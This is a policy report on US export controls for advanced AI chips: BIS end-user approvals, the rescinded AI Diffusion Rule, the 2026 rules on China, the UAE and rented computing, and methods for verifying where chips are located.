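A government can use the same discretion for purposes unrelated to safety. BIS approved earlier chip exports to the Emirates on the condition that the country commit to matching investments in American AI infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*. When the United States improved the country's status in July 2026, it cited Emirati help against Iran. The Straits Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* reports that the Emirates became the only member of its new group outside the multilateral export control regimes.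 BIS also cited the country's commitment to preventing diversion, so the decision is not evidence that Emirati safeguards were poor. But another government could reasonably conclude that investment and military help count for at least as much as passing an inspection.

Bargaining of this kind can discourage companies that expect it from seeking certification. A buyer has to open its records and pay for better security before it knows whether it will get the chips. Once the buyer has spent the $10 million, the exporting government can demand something more, and the buyer may agree because it can't recover the money. Economists call this a hold-up problem. If the certificate is sufficient for export, the government can't add demands after the buyer has spent the money.

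An exporting government can still regain discretion by controlling who receives the certificate. Commercial companies in the Emirates can apply for approval, but Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* explains that BIS assesses each applicant against American national security and foreign policy interests and considers its compliance record. An approved company has fairly secure access, but approval involves the same kind of judgment as an ordinary license. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises exporters to continue full reviews of restricted parties, end uses and sanctions even when every party has approval.

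The government can also change what an approval allows. Holland & Knight report that the rules of November 2026 removed the special authorization for approved data centers, along with two license exceptions from the diffusion rule. A government's promise that certification will be sufficient for export is therefore weak if the same government grants the certificates and can rewrite the rule without notice.

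How much this matters depends on which of the four rules a government starts from. A certificate that is sufficient but not necessary for export is probably the easiest to introduce, because no existing buyer loses access. But trusted companies then have little reason to accept inspection. The burden of inspection therefore falls on distrusted companies, which may see the system as aimed at them.

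Making a certificate both necessary and sufficient treats the Oslo and Shenzhen companies alike and leaves the least room for bargaining. It also makes the certifier's errors more harmful, because no official could block sales to a dangerous buyer that was wrongly certified or allow sales to a safe one that was wrongly refused. The United States would have to stop exempting most allied buyers and give up its right to refuse Chinese ones.

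Treating the certificate only as evidence makes most sense while the certifier is new. Officials could compare its findings with what buyers later did, and bind themselves to the certificates only if they proved reliable. But few companies will pay for a certificate with no definite benefit, which would leave officials with few cases to learn from.

A government could reduce that difficulty by making the certificate sufficient for small orders, and necessary but not sufficient for large ones. Certified buyers would know that their small orders would be approved, and officials could still block large sales, where a mistake would do the most harm. The size limit would have to apply to the total purchased over time by all companies under common ownership, or a company could split a large order among its subsidiaries.

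## What did the United States ask of firms under its validated end-user programs?

BIS began approving foreign companies in advance as validated end users in 2007. It added a version of the program for data centers in October 2024 and revised that version three months later as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the practical experience comes from chip plants that used the older program.

### What the chip plants agreed to

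The original program came to cover buyers in China and India. Applicants wrote to BIS, and a committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments reviewed their requests. The committee looked for a record of civilian business and compliance with American export controls. It also considered the applicant's dealings with other companies and ability to meet the program's conditions. BIS explains in the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) that the program excludes goods controlled for missile technology or crime control reasons.

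Before the first shipment, the exporter had to get a signed certification from the buyer. According to the text published by CustomsMobile, a site that reprints customs regulations, the buyer promised to use the goods only for authorized purposes, keep records, and let US officials visit to check. The promise to allow visits is the most valuable, because American inspectors have no legal power to enter a factory in China, though the Chinese government could presumably still keep them out. Companies that re-exported goods to an approved buyer also filed yearly reports with BIS.

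Approval became much more valuable after October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China. In 2023, BIS expanded the approvals of a few foreign chipmakers so they could bring most American equipment into their Chinese plants without individual licenses.

It reversed that policy in August 2025, when BIS announced that it would withdraw the status of Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese subsidiaries, and of a former Intel plant in Dalian that SK Hynix had bought. TSMC's plant in Nanjing also lost its status. All the withdrawals took effect on 31 December 2025. BIS called the arrangement a loophole that put American companies at a disadvantage, since no American-owned chip plant in China had the same privilege. It did not cite diversion of equipment as a reason for the decision.

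BIS said it intended to license what the existing plants needed to keep running, but not equipment to expand or upgrade them. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC then received annual licenses for 2026. A company that relied on open-ended approval when it spent billions of dollars on a plant it can't move now has to apply again every year.

### The data center version of 2024

When BIS extended preapproval to data centers in October 2024, it asked for much more information about customers and computing, because a data center operator can misuse its chips simply by renting them out.

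The 2024 rule required an applicant to list its current and potential customers, unless a law prevented it, and to describe any business with organizations on American sanctions and export blacklists. The applicant also had to estimate how much computing power each kind of use would need. The rest of the application covered security, including who could enter the building, how the applicant would log activity on its network, and how it would keep out equipment from prohibited suppliers.

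A company could qualify only if its government approached the Commerce and State departments with assurances that the technology would be used safely and securely. American officials would also consider the country's own export controls. A well-run company could therefore fail to qualify because its government was slow, uninterested or on bad terms with Washington. But the United States would have a government to complain to if the company broke its promises.

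If the committee approved, BIS would send a letter listing the permitted items and any conditions. BIS's examples of conditions included barring anyone who worked for a blacklisted organization and refusing to supply computing power above a set threshold to countries of concern. BIS later imposed a limit similar to the second example on rented computing worldwide, in November 2026.

The data center would report twice a year on its stock of chips, how it was using them, and who its customers were. US officials could inspect the site and the records. The reports alone would have left gaps, because a customer could rent chips for a two-month training run and leave before the next report. An inspector would then have to find the run in the company's logs.

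The Malaysian company with 4,000 H100s on order would not have needed this version of the program. In 2024, it covered only destinations where advanced chips needed a license, and Malaysia was not yet one of them.

### A license requirement for the whole world

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a license for advanced chips in every country, but exempted the buyers that BIS trusted most. It put the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Taiwan, Germany and the United Kingdom, in the most favored group. Companies headquartered and located in those countries could generally buy chips without a license if they certified that they would not pass the chips on to companies from outside the group, or rent those companies enough computing power to train a controlled frontier model.

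BIS did not change its strict controls on China, Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries. Every remaining country fell into a middle group, which included Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, but also Switzerland and Poland. A buyer in the middle group could receive a small number of chips each year under a license exception. To receive more, it had to compete for a share of its country's fixed allocation or become a validated end user.

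BIS had previously worried about even small numbers of chips reaching a hostile army. With this rule, it also tried to control where companies could build clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. It set the national allocations low partly to limit diversion and partly, by its own account, to encourage companies to qualify for preapproval.

BIS split the data center program into universal and national status. Universal status was for companies based in the United States or the 18 allies, and a single approval would let them build data centers almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. National status was also open to companies from the middle group, with a separate limit for each country where they operated. The owner of the chips had to apply, and if another company operated the chips, it needed approval too.

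### What an approved company had to do

The Bureau of Industry and Security's guidelines for both kinds of approval were much more demanding than the 2024 outline. A data center had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security standard for commercial cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. The site needed either guards patrolling around the clock or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. The company also had to install tamper detection and plan for an attempt to seize its chips.

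Many of the other requirements concerned China. An approved company and its parents and subsidiaries could have no ties, including joint research projects, to the militaries or military intelligence services BIS was concerned about. The company had to end any dependence on Chinese AI chips and advanced networking equipment, report almost any Chinese ownership stake, and follow American rules on investing in foreign technology even if it was not American. It could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the Chinese government.

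If the Malaysian company had used Huawei AI chips elsewhere in its business, it would have had to stop relying on them before it could qualify for large numbers of American chips. This condition may have had a security purpose, but it would also have helped American chipmakers keep customers.

The company had to give BIS a full count of its chips, site by site, each February and August, including any it had lost, damaged or sold. It had to keep records for five years and tell BIS if it stopped meeting a requirement. BIS could respond to a breach by withdrawing the company's status in one country or worldwide, or by refusing it further chips.

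For National status, the 2024 assurances became a formal arrangement between the company's government and the United States. Either government could cancel the arrangement, and BIS could then withdraw the company's status even if the company had done nothing wrong.

BIS's guidelines included safeguards against theft, military use and human rights abuses, but they did not require an approved company to test its models for dangerous behavior. Trager and colleagues proposed an international body for a different purpose, to check whether countries enforced safety standards for AI.

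### How much a certificate was worth

At about 15,800 TPP for each H100, BIS's limits convert as follows:

| Limit for buyers in the middle group | TPP | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| License exception, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| National allocation for 2025–2027, shared by buyers without approval | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One company with National status, in one country: early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
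| The same company: end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| The same company: end of 2026 | 4,272.75 million | 270,000 |
| The same company: 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

The company limits are cumulative, so a firm with 100,000 chips at the end of 2025 could have added 170,000 in 2026. By 2027, one approved company could have held more than six times as many chips as all the unapproved buyers in its country combined, unless that country's government had negotiated a larger allocation.

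In early 2025, an approved company's limit was lower than the national allocation, but the company did not have to share its limit. By the end of that year, the company could have held twice the national allocation.

Approving a company also helped other buyers in its country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that chips exported to an approved company would not count against the national allocation. Several companies could hold National status in the same country, each with its own limit. A government that wanted more chips for its universities and smaller firms therefore had a reason to help its largest data center company qualify. This was probably a better incentive for the government than a reward that went only to the company.

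Even with a perfect record, the company could not have matched the leading American developers, because BIS set the limits at about the size of cluster it expected frontier developers to have needed 12 months earlier. Approved companies also needed separate permission to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations outside the favored group of countries.

That second restriction was important because even the first company limit allowed enough chips for a training run that BIS wanted to prevent. At half their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, 40,000 H100s can perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months. BIS could not have detected such a run by counting chips, so it would have needed reliable information about what the company was using them for.

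### The limits on Universal holders

Companies with Universal status had limits set as shares of their total AI computing power. At least 75% had to stay in the United States and the 18 allied countries, and no more than 7% could go to any one country outside that group. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. BIS measured these shares by the combined TPP of the advanced chips that the company and all its parents and subsidiaries owned, so ten old chips could count for less than one new one.

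An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have to keep 500,000 of them in the United States. It could place up to 250,000 in middle-group countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one of them, such as Malaysia, so it would need at least four of these countries to use its full allowance.

Under these percentages, a company could expand abroad as long as it also expanded at home, whereas a company with National status had a fixed ceiling. The percentages also reduced middle-group governments' influence over the biggest cloud companies. For example, even if Malaysia offered cheap land and electricity for a huge data center, a company might have to decline because it had not built enough elsewhere.

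### Why the rule never took effect

BIS published the rule in the last week of the Biden administration and gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply. The Tech Portal's *Trump administration scraps Biden-era 'AI Diffusion Rule' amid backlash and diplomatic concerns* (2025) reports that Nvidia, Oracle and others objected that the rule would damage their foreign business. Nvidia and AMD argued that buyers who faced limits would turn to Chinese suppliers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had sent 120 countries the message that they couldn't necessarily count on the United States for the AI they needed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*.

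These companies had an interest in selling more chips and cloud services, but governments also objected, mainly to the ranking of countries. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in the favored group. A European Commission spokesman said that EU countries should be able to buy advanced American chips without limits, and that they were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

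On 13 May, two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would formally rescind it later. BIS called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler replacement, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

The replacement took a year and a half. An early draft, which the department withdrew in March 2026, would have kept several of the old conditions. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, the draft offered quick approval for orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and required preauthorization and American inspections for medium-sized projects. An operator that wanted 200,000 or more in one country would have had to obtain assurances from its government and invest in American AI infrastructure. The investment requirement went further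 than the Diffusion Rule's guidelines because it would have made buyers pay for something other than the security of the chips.

Meanwhile, the old text remained in the regulations, and CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* still showed the data center guidelines in August 2026. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to judge for themselves the risk of ignoring a rule that the government had announced it would not enforce but had not repealed. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's auditors to decide whether that announcement was itself a rule under federal law.

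The confusion spread to controls that BIS still enforced. In May 2026, BIS had to issue guidance confirming that the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies had needed licenses for advanced chips since 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

BIS finally rescinded the rule in November 2026, along with its country groups and the whole data center program, as Katten report.

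### Did any data center qualify?

It is unclear whether BIS ever approved a data center under either version. An approval would have been public, because BIS was supposed to add each approved company to a list in its regulations. The government prepared for approvals. A notice titled *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* announced codes that exporters could enter on their shipping declarations for Universal and National buyers, but it doesn't show that anyone used them.

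Companies also had little time to qualify. The program was seven months old when the Commerce Department abandoned the Diffusion Rule, and the new limits and security guidelines had been in the regulations for the last four of those months. Companies could have applied during that period, since BIS had made the approvals available immediately for those able to move quickly, but a company from the middle group of countries would first have needed its government to reach an arrangement with the United States. If no data center qualified, the short schedule might explain that more than any unwillingness to accept the conditions.

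The rule is useful evidence of what a government thought it could demand and how strongly allies would resent being ranked. BIS and Nvidia disagreed over whether buyers subject to limits would have sought certification or gone to Chinese suppliers, and the rule can't resolve that dispute because the buyers never had to choose. There is also no inspection record to show whether American officials would have caught an approved data center renting its chips to a prohibited customer.

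## What must a firm do to receive American AI chips under the rules of 2026?

After abandoning the Diffusion Rule, which ranked the whole world, BIS issued separate rules for separate problems in 2026. A January rule covers sales of certain chips to China, a July rule covers the United Arab Emirates, and a November rule covers rented computing power and five countries where BIS fears diversion. The United States can change these rules alone, and no international body certifies anyone under them.

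### Selling to China

Since January, BIS has reviewed some applications to sell AI chips to China case by case. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, its older H100 and AMD's MI325X are within both limits. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so manufacturers can't design new chips to fit just under the limits.

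The exporter must promise not to delay American orders for any of its advanced chips, not only the model it wants to sell. A company with a backlog for its newest chips could therefore struggle to get approval to sell older ones, though BIS allows for normal lead times. The exporter must also show that chip plants won't divert capacity from American users to make chips for China.

BIS applies the 50% volume limit to cumulative totals, counted from the day the model first shipped to American customers until the day of the application. If Nvidia had shipped 1 million H200s to American customers by then, it could send up to 500,000 to China and Macau. The rule's preamble expresses the limit in shipments and the regulation expresses it in TPP, but the two should agree for a single model because each unit has the same TPP. A chip made only for China would have an allowance of zero. The allowance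 for an older model stops growing once American customers switch to newer ones.

The Chinese buyer must describe its physical security and customer checks to the U.S. government through the exporter. It must also name every intended remote customer that is in China, Russia, Iran or five other countries, or whose ultimate parent company is there. For a Chinese cloud company, that is probably most of its customers. The exporter must confirm that no military user or blacklisted organization will get remote access.

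The conditions also cover models trained on the chips. Neither the cloud company nor its customers may share the weights of such a model with anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. Chinese developers often publish their weights, which this condition appears to prohibit for models trained on these chips. BIS could do little about weights that were already public, but it could refuse the next application.

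Before each shipment, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claimed. The laboratory can test a sample it chooses. It must have its headquarters in the United States, run the tests there, and have no stake in the sale beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time for any reason, and the exporters that used it then lose case-by-case review until they name another. BIS says it will routinely confirm other parts of the application itself, but the rules don't require anyone independent to visit the data center.

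Case-by-case review applies only to chips exported from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to go through the United States before they can go to China. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the United States raised tariffs on chips defined by the same performance thresholds at about the same time. Importers would probably have to pay these tariffs on chips bound for China too.

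Good security and customer checks are nearly required for a Chinese data center to receive chips, but they are never enough on their own. Passing also gives the company no lasting status. The exporter has to make its case again with each application, and a second supplier would have to start from the beginning.

### The Emirates: a place on the list

In July, BIS moved the United Arab Emirates from a group of countries whose members need a license for advanced chips to one it generally reserves for close allies. Under the rules BIS was then enforcing, the move would have opened chip sales to most companies in the country. But BIS kept the license requirement for recipients it had not approved, so the move alone did little for an ordinary Emirati data center.

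Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets Emirati government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces, receive chips without a license, but not state-owned companies or government contractors. Eight American companies and their subsidiaries also qualify. Mondaq lists the eight as Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI. Other American companies must apply for a license.

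The two approved Emirati companies are G42, an AI and cloud computing group in Abu Dhabi, and its subsidiary Core42, which runs data centers. BIS approved them in the rule itself, for 270 days. To keep their status after 6 April 2027, they must either become American companies or apply through the ordinary process. The preamble doesn't explain what becoming an American company would involve. If it meant moving a headquarters or changing owners, they couldn't meet that condition through good conduct in their data centers.

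Other companies can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. An approval can be limited. For example, G42 and Core42 may receive chips, but they can't use the license exception for military and other sensitive goods that the rule opened to the eight American companies.

The criteria are American security and foreign policy interests and the applicant's compliance record, which give a company very little idea of how to prepare. The July rule has no equivalent of the Diffusion Rule's detailed security guidelines. National Law Review notes that BIS had given no guidance on what to put in a request, and that the regulation BIS told applicants to follow does not address requests of this kind. A 30-day deadline is attractive to a buyer, but a company can't judge whether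 better security is worth paying for without knowing what BIS will take into account.

According to Mondaq, only the ultimate consignee and the end users must be on the list, not purchasers or intermediate consignees. A bank could therefore buy chips for G42 to use, and a freight company could hold them in transit, without either needing approval.

The exemption for the most powerful chips initially had a weak legal basis. In July, the regulations still contained the Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement, and the new regulatory text exempted only a less powerful class. For the most powerful class, BIS promised in the preamble not to enforce the requirement against approved recipients. G42 relied on this promise until November, when BIS replaced the worldwide requirement with narrower ones.

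A listed company doesn't need this license, and an unlisted Emirati company can still apply for one. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), a law firm's summary of the November rule, gives the review policy for the Emirates as a presumption of approval. BIS says that listed companies must still follow its restrictions on particular uses and users, which include the November limit on renting to Chinese companies. G42 would need a license if it crossed that limit.

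Saudi buyers have no equivalent of the list that gives approved Emirati companies standing permission. Saudi Arabia is in country group D:4, so its companies need a license and depend on the terms of each one. The presumption is approval unless the buyer has a parent company in China or another embargoed country.

### The dispute over MGX

BIS did not put MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm, on the approved list, so MGX still needs licenses. But BIS said in the July rule that it intends to review license applications involving MGX favorably when they are for sending semiconductors and servers to the Emirates.

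Senator Elizabeth Warren called the decision corrupt over MGX's ties to a company affiliated with President Trump's family. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report republished by ChinaTechNews.com, says MGX invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by that company, World Liberty Financial. Warren also said, in the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026), that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial. She asked the Secretary of Commerce and the head of BIS to testify.

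The government gave different reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for American security interests, including the war against Iran. In the rule's preamble, BIS adds that the UAE has built up its own export controls and that BIS keeps an export control officer there. CNBC found no evidence in the rule that the financial dealings had influenced the decision.

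The lack of evidence in the rule doesn't settle much, because an agency would be unlikely to record such an influence in its own regulation. The stated reasons explain why the United States might trust the Emirates as a country, but the preamble names MGX without explaining why it deserves better treatment than another Emirati investment firm.

Warren also raised a security objection that doesn't depend on anyone having acted improperly. In an August letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, she cited reports that American intelligence had intercepted communications about a Chinese plan to steal technology through G42. She also cited a Politico report that government staff had warned of major security risks before the White House went ahead. BIS does not explain in the preamble how G42 met the criteria it set for later applicants, so an outsider can't tell whether BIS investigated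 the reports and found them wrong, or accepted the risk for the sake of the alliance.

### Renting to Chinese companies

The November rule is already in force, although BIS is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027. Its main provision is the worldwide limit of 12 million TPP on renting to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. A supplier needs a license if it knows its chips are going to a data center that exceeds or will exceed the limit.

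The limit is about 750 H100s, less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer import each year as a small order. It applies to the computing power that Chinese companies use, not to the size of the data center, so an operator with 100,000 chips needs no license under this provision if it rents only 500 H100s to Chinese companies.

BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers" so that an operator cannot get around the limit by dividing a Chinese customer's work between them. Holland & Knight describes these as separate sites that can operate as a single pool because they are linked physically or digitally. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve Chinese-owned customers from the rest.

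Because a Chinese company might also rent through someone else, BIS counts computing provided "for" a Chinese company as well as to one. If a start-up in Singapore rents chips to train a model for a company in Beijing, its use can count toward the limit even though it has no Chinese owner. Holland & Knight note that the same applies to a customer that supplies models to a Chinese company. A data center can check who owns a customer in company records, but to find out whom the customer builds models for, it has to see the customer's contracts or rely on the customer to answer honestly.

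One exemption covers "commercial recommender systems," the software that ranks products or posts for users of a shop or social network. A data center can rent any amount of computing power to a Chinese company if it provides the computing only for such systems and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software don't qualify. The exemption protects a large ordinary business from a rule about advanced AI, but the same chips can do either job, so someone would have to check that the customer had not switched from ranking videos to generating them.

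### The Malaysian order under the November rule

The Malaysian company's 4,000 H100s have a combined TPP of about 63 million, so it could rent nearly a fifth of them to Chinese companies before reaching the limit of 12 million. Suppose it plans to rent 500 to a company in Shenzhen and 300 to the Singaporean start-up that trains models for Beijing. Each customer is under the limit alone, but together they use about 12.6 million. Most law firms describe the limit as covering Chinese companies collectively, so the Malaysian company should add the two together. It would have to rent out about 50 fewer chips or get a license.

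Lawyers differ on what follows if the Malaysian company won't tell its supplier about these customers. Holland & Knight and WilmerHale read the rule to mean that the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use. National Law Review (2026) calls the refusal a red flag, which leaves the supplier more room to be reassured by other evidence, such as an auditor's report. The supplier must also warn the Malaysian company that a later change to a restricted use will need permission from BIS.

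Even if the company drops the start-up and stays below the limit, the sale still needs the license that the November rule requires for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips are for. BIS reviews these applications case by case, considering the effect on American security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and how closely the country cooperates with BIS on enforcement. The company can improve its records, but the last two factors depend on Malaysia's government. Under the published criteria, being a careful firm is relevant to the decision but neither necessary nor sufficient for approval.

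A firm with an American parent company would not need this country license, as long as the supplier reported to BIS each month. The report has to name the parties and their parents, the destination, any additional end users, and the model, quantity and TPP of the chips. The exemption does not require an inspection of the data center. As National Law Review describes it, either the ultimate consignee or the end user has to be American, whereas the Emirati exemption requires the consignee and every end user to have approval.

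WilmerHale points out that the limit on renting has no exception for data centers run by American companies. If an American group bought the Malaysian company, its supplier could stop applying for country licenses but would still have to ask who rented the chips.

Suppose the Malaysian company has been renting 1,000 older H100s to the Shenzhen company since 2025. A data center that was providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies before the rule came out has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license to continue. BIS didn't define "significant" here, but A&O Shearman think it reasonable to expect that it covers anything above 12 million TPP. The 1,000 H100s provide nearly 16 million. An operator that misses the deadline would "face future export restrictions," so the Malaysian company could lose its new order because of chips it bought years earlier.

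The operator must obtain the license by the deadline, not merely apply for it, so it depends on how fast BIS works. WilmerHale adds that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition these licenses would lift. The company might reasonably ask why it needs permission for something that no regulation clearly forbids, but objecting would put its future supply of chips at risk.

If the Shenzhen company wanted more than half of the data center's computing power, an older restriction would apply too. BIS has long required a license to export advanced chips "for" a company with a Chinese parent. It now says this requirement always covered cases where such a company was the main remote user, and tells companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Many operators may not have read the restriction that way, because BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not itself subject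 to export rules. Morrison Foerster calls several of BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable.

### Approval for chip designers

The November rule also tightened a test that applies to firms at an earlier stage, when they have their own chip designs manufactured. Plants that make advanced logic chips must presume that a design is a controlled data center chip. They could previously overcome this presumption in several ways, such as by attesting to what the finished chip contained. BIS has removed or narrowed those options for designers from certain countries, including the five that now need licenses. These designers generally need to be approved or authorized by BIS.

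Holland & Knight observes that designers headquartered outside Taiwan and two groups of favored countries cannot qualify as "authorized." This excludes designers from Israel, an American ally with an important chip industry, unless they already have the separate "approved" status. Without that status, such companies almost always need a license to get their own chips back from the factory.

### The same chips, different buyers

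The rules treat buyers very differently even when they order the same H100s and promise the same precautions.

| Buyer | License for the chips? | Review of an application |
|---|---|---|
| Company in China, buying from the United States | Yes | Case by case if the exporter supplies every certification; otherwise a presumption of denial |
| Chinese-owned company in Malaysia | Yes | Presumption of denial under the January rule |
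| Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia | Yes | Case by case |
| American-owned company in Malaysia | No, if the supplier reports monthly | None |
| Listed company in the Emirates | No | None |
| Unlisted Emirati company | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| Saudi company | Yes | Presumption of approval |

The limit on renting to Chinese companies applies to all the buyers outside China as well.

Oddly, the rules can treat a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary more harshly than its parent. A company in Shenzhen that wants H100s for a data center at home can have its application reviewed case by case. If its Malaysian subsidiary orders the same chips, the January rule presumes denial. If the company rents 1,000 of them from a Malaysian operator, BIS reviews the operator's application case by case. The January preamble doesn't explain why the subsidiary is treated differently, but BIS may have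 wanted chips for Chinese companies to go through American laboratories and count against the volume limit. A&O Shearman's short summary of the November rule could also be read to mean that case-by-case review extends to companies headquartered in China wherever they are located, which would narrow the difference.

### Does BIS have the power to regulate renting?

The provisions on rented computing power could be the least legally secure. American export law gives BIS authority over goods, software and technology, and a customer who rents a chip receives none of these. BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it restrict foreign adversaries' access to controlled technology through cloud services. The law firm WilmerHale thinks that support suggests BIS believed it needed a new law. The bill had not become law when BIS issued the rule, and WilmerHale doubts whether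 existing law authorizes every part of the rule.

BIS can defend much of the rule. It requires a license from whoever exports or transfers the chips, and it treats a switch to a prohibited use as a transfer within the country where the chips are, even if they don't move. This argument is strongest for new shipments, which BIS has always been able to restrict by intended use. It is weaker for a data center whose chips arrived lawfully years ago, if the only change is that someone logs in from Shenzhen.

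Agencies may also have disagreed over the rule. WilmerHale infers this from BIS's announcement, which credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule and directing its release. A company deciding whether to restructure its business around the 12 million TPP limit therefore has to consider that BIS might change the limit after the comment period, or that a court might reject it.

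Congress could remove the legal doubt by passing the Remote Access Security Act. A second bill, the Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require controlled chips to have a means of confirming their location. If the outgoing Congress doesn't pass a bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters would have to reintroduce it.

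## How can compliance be checked, and how can it be evaded?

The Malaysian company in effect promises that its 4,000 H100s are in the building, that its customers are the companies named in its records, that its security keeps thieves away from the chips and the models running on them, and that no customer is using the chips for a training run that the rules forbid. An inspector might test each of these claims, but inspectors have much better tools for finding chips than for learning what they are computing.

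| Claim | Method | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The chips are in place | Visits by inspectors | In use |
| | Location checks using signal delay | In use through Nvidia software; no legal requirement yet |
| | A central registry of chips | On paper |
| The customers are genuine | Client records and ownership checks | In use |
| Security is adequate | Yearly outside assessment | Part of a 2025 US rule that BIS never enforced |
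| | Cryptographic proof of a chip's identity and configuration | In use on newer Nvidia chips |
| No prohibited training run | Accounting for chip-hours and re-running samples of work | On paper |
| | Limits on data moving between groups of chips | On paper, but close to existing technology |
| | A tamper-proof processor attached to each chip | Proposed designs |

### Are the chips in the building?

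The simplest check is for an inspector to visit and compare the serial numbers in the racks with those on the export papers to see whether any servers are missing. American prosecutors allege that one group evaded such checks while diverting servers containing Nvidia chips to China. In March 2026, they charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two other men with conspiracy. Prosecutors say the scheme produced about $2.5 billion in sales from 2024 onward, and that the servers went first to a company in Southeast Asia, which supplied false paperwork. According to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* (2026), the group kept thousands of empty dummy servers to fool inspectors, and security cameras recorded workers using a hair dryer to move serial number stickers from real servers to dummies.

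*Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the three, outside contractor Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty, while Liaw denies the charges. The third man was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Super Micro itself is not a defendant.

A sticker on a server doesn't prove which chips are inside. An inspector could get better evidence by switching the server on and checking the chip's digital certificate. Nvidia builds a certificate into each of its data center chips at the factory, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), so a dummy server would not have one.

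The same ability makes remote checks possible. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server times the round trip. Since nothing travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets its reply over fiber within 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than about 500 km away. Shenzhen is roughly 2,500 km away, so a round trip to there would take at least 25 milliseconds.

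A slow reply is harder to interpret, because it can come from a distant chip or from a congested network. A smuggler can add delay but can't remove it, so a chip in Shenzhen can't pass as one in Kuala Lumpur unless someone has copied its key. With the key, an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur could answer in the chip's place. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider protecting the key the main security problem for this method.

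Researchers broadly agree that using signal delay to check a chip's location is practical. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, covers several alternatives and found that developers could probably add this method in software alone at fairly low cost. The paper adds that signal delay is harder to fake than GPS but much less precise. It can show whether a chip is in Malaysia or southern China, but not whether it is in a data center or the warehouse next door.

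CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University, published the most recent comparison, *Tracking AI Chips*, in September 2026. The paper favors signal-delay checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads, over video inspections, inventory software and having operators mail chips in. CSET also warns that location checks have serious shortcomings that have had too little attention.

A chip's reported location is useful only if someone knows where the chip is supposed to be. CSET therefore recommends making a single body responsible for tracking each chip's intended location and checking that the chip is there, however many times it is resold. No such registry of intended locations exists yet.

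### Nvidia's own condition

Nvidia already has a working system called Fleet Intelligence. A program that the operator installs on its servers sends readings such as power use, temperature and network delay to a service that Nvidia runs. The system works with the H100's generation of chips and the two that followed, but according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), only the two newer generations can prove cryptographically that their components are genuine and their configuration intact. The Malaysian company's H100s could report their location, but with weaker proof that the report came from them.

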